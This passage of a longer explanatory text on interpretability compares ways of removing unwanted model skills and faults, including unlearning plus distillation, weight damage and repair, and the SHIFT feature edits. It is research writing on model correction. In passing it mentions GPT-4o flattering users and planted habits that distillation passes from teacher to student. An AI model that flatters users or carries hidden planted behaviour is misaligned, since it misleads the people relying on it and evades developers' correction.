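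To see why, suppose a network's skill is s × g, where s is what it has stored and g controls how much of it reaches the output. At first s is 5 and g is 1. To make the output 0, training can set g to 0 and leave s alone, which is a smaller change than reducing s from 5 to 0. Restoring g then brings the skill back. A new network trained to copy the corrected outputs starts without the stored skill and can't learn it from those outputs. Real networks don't divide so neatly, but the experiment fits this model. The correction lasts because the new network reproduces the outputs without the original mechanism, which would be a defect in a transcoder.

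Developers don't usually have a model that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the skill with ordinary unlearning methods and used the resulting model as the teacher for a new network. With all three methods they tried, the student resisted relearning better than its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the worst teacher's student benefited less than the best teacher's. The best teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and had 1.3% on the unwanted operations, while the worst had 62% and 6.8%.

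Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

If α is 0, the network doesn't change, and if α and β are both 1, it starts from scratch. The damaged network was then trained to copy the suppressed one. More damage made it more resistant to relearning but also made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, it was as resistant as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. People had to label only 0.01% of the training data instead of all of it.

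For a commercial model, even 60% of the cost of training would be far more than the cost of an edit or a prompt. The results were also weaker in a more realistic test. When Lee and colleagues removed knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, the new version resisted relearning better, but its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU was 4.88% lower. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the network with too little data, equal to 0.015% of the original training text.

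Distillation also passes on whatever the teacher still does, as it did with the planted habits in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Someone therefore has to identify the unwanted behavior and get the teacher to stop it before distillation. A student may also lose abilities that rarely appear in the data it copies, just as a surrogate with high average fidelity can miss a rare fault.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

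An explanation can help people decide what to correct, such as a misleading cue or a gap in the data. It can also help them make the correction, by identifying which parts of the model to change. People often conflate these two uses when they argue about whether explanations lead to better corrections, but the evidence for the two is very different.

The steering benchmarks test only the second use, because every method is told which concept to produce. On that task, methods guided by explanations of features have so far done worse than a good prompt or a little training. Distillation doesn't use an explanation of the model's parts for either purpose. The researchers chose to remove Korean, then trained a student model to copy a model that no longer used it.

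In the profession classifier, the explanation was most important for diagnosis. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the features that SHIFT had identified raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and retraining added another 18.9. Retraining worked because people had looked inside the model and ruled out the cues it should not use. The biased data had not changed, so retraining without removing the features would have produced the original classifier again. On Pythia-70M, most of the gain came from the edit, which added 26.6 points, while retraining added 4.6.

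Evidence from outside a model can also reveal what is wrong with it. The decision tree did this for the model of diabetes risk, and GPT-4o's answers revealed its flattery. The case for looking inside is strongest when the available data don't reveal the cause, as with the biographies.

Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a system that would connect the two uses. In its example, a family doctor asks why a model suggested iron deficiency and notices that it relied on an assumption that doesn't hold for her patient's group. She explains the mistake in ordinary medical language. An AI agent then finds the parts of the model responsible, compares several ways of editing them, checks the side effects and makes a permanent change. It would also have to check that the model can still diagnose iron deficiency in other patients.

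This research plan has no results yet. It divides the work sensibly, since the doctor can recognise a bad assumption without knowing where the model stores it. But the methods Barez lists for the agent are mostly internal edits, and he presents them as an alternative to prompting and conventional fine-tuning. Those two do well in the benchmarks, so the agent should be free to choose them too.

### Crossing diagnoses with corrections

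Existing comparisons differ in which resources they count. AxBench leaves out the computing used to train the autoencoders, and the running times for the profession classifier leave out the hours people spent reading features. A fair comparison would give every team the same total budget for computing, labelled examples and staff time, and would count a share of the resources that went into any tool against the budget of each team that used it.

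The organisers would prepare models with several kinds of fault, including reliance on a misleading cue, knowledge the model should not have and an unwanted habit. For each model, they would write a short complaint with a few examples of the fault. Some teams would diagnose the fault by looking inside the model, and others by querying it and fitting surrogates. Each diagnosis would go to several correction teams. One would edit the model's internals, another would retrain or distil it, and a third would change its prompt or add a rule outside it. For comparison, some correction teams would receive only the complaint.

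A separate group would test every corrected model on reworded requests, on other languages, and on a long list of abilities that the correction should not have changed. It would then train the models further, first on ordinary data and later on data chosen to bring the fault back. Since most methods can fix the fault more often by doing more damage, the organisers would compare damage among corrections that fixed the fault equally often, and success among corrections that did equal damage.

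Suppose that, at equal damage, the fault remained in these percentages of test cases:

| | Internal edit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from inside | 12% | 5% |
| Diagnosis from outside | 22% | 15% |

Here a diagnosis from inside the model lowers the figure by 10 points whichever correction follows, and retraining lowers it by 7 points whichever diagnosis came first. Engineers would do best to find the fault by looking inside the model and then retrain the model. If the two rows were the same, querying the model would be enough for the diagnosis. If internal edits left fewer faults than retraining in both rows, and the faults returned no sooner, knowing the mechanism would have helped with the repair itself.
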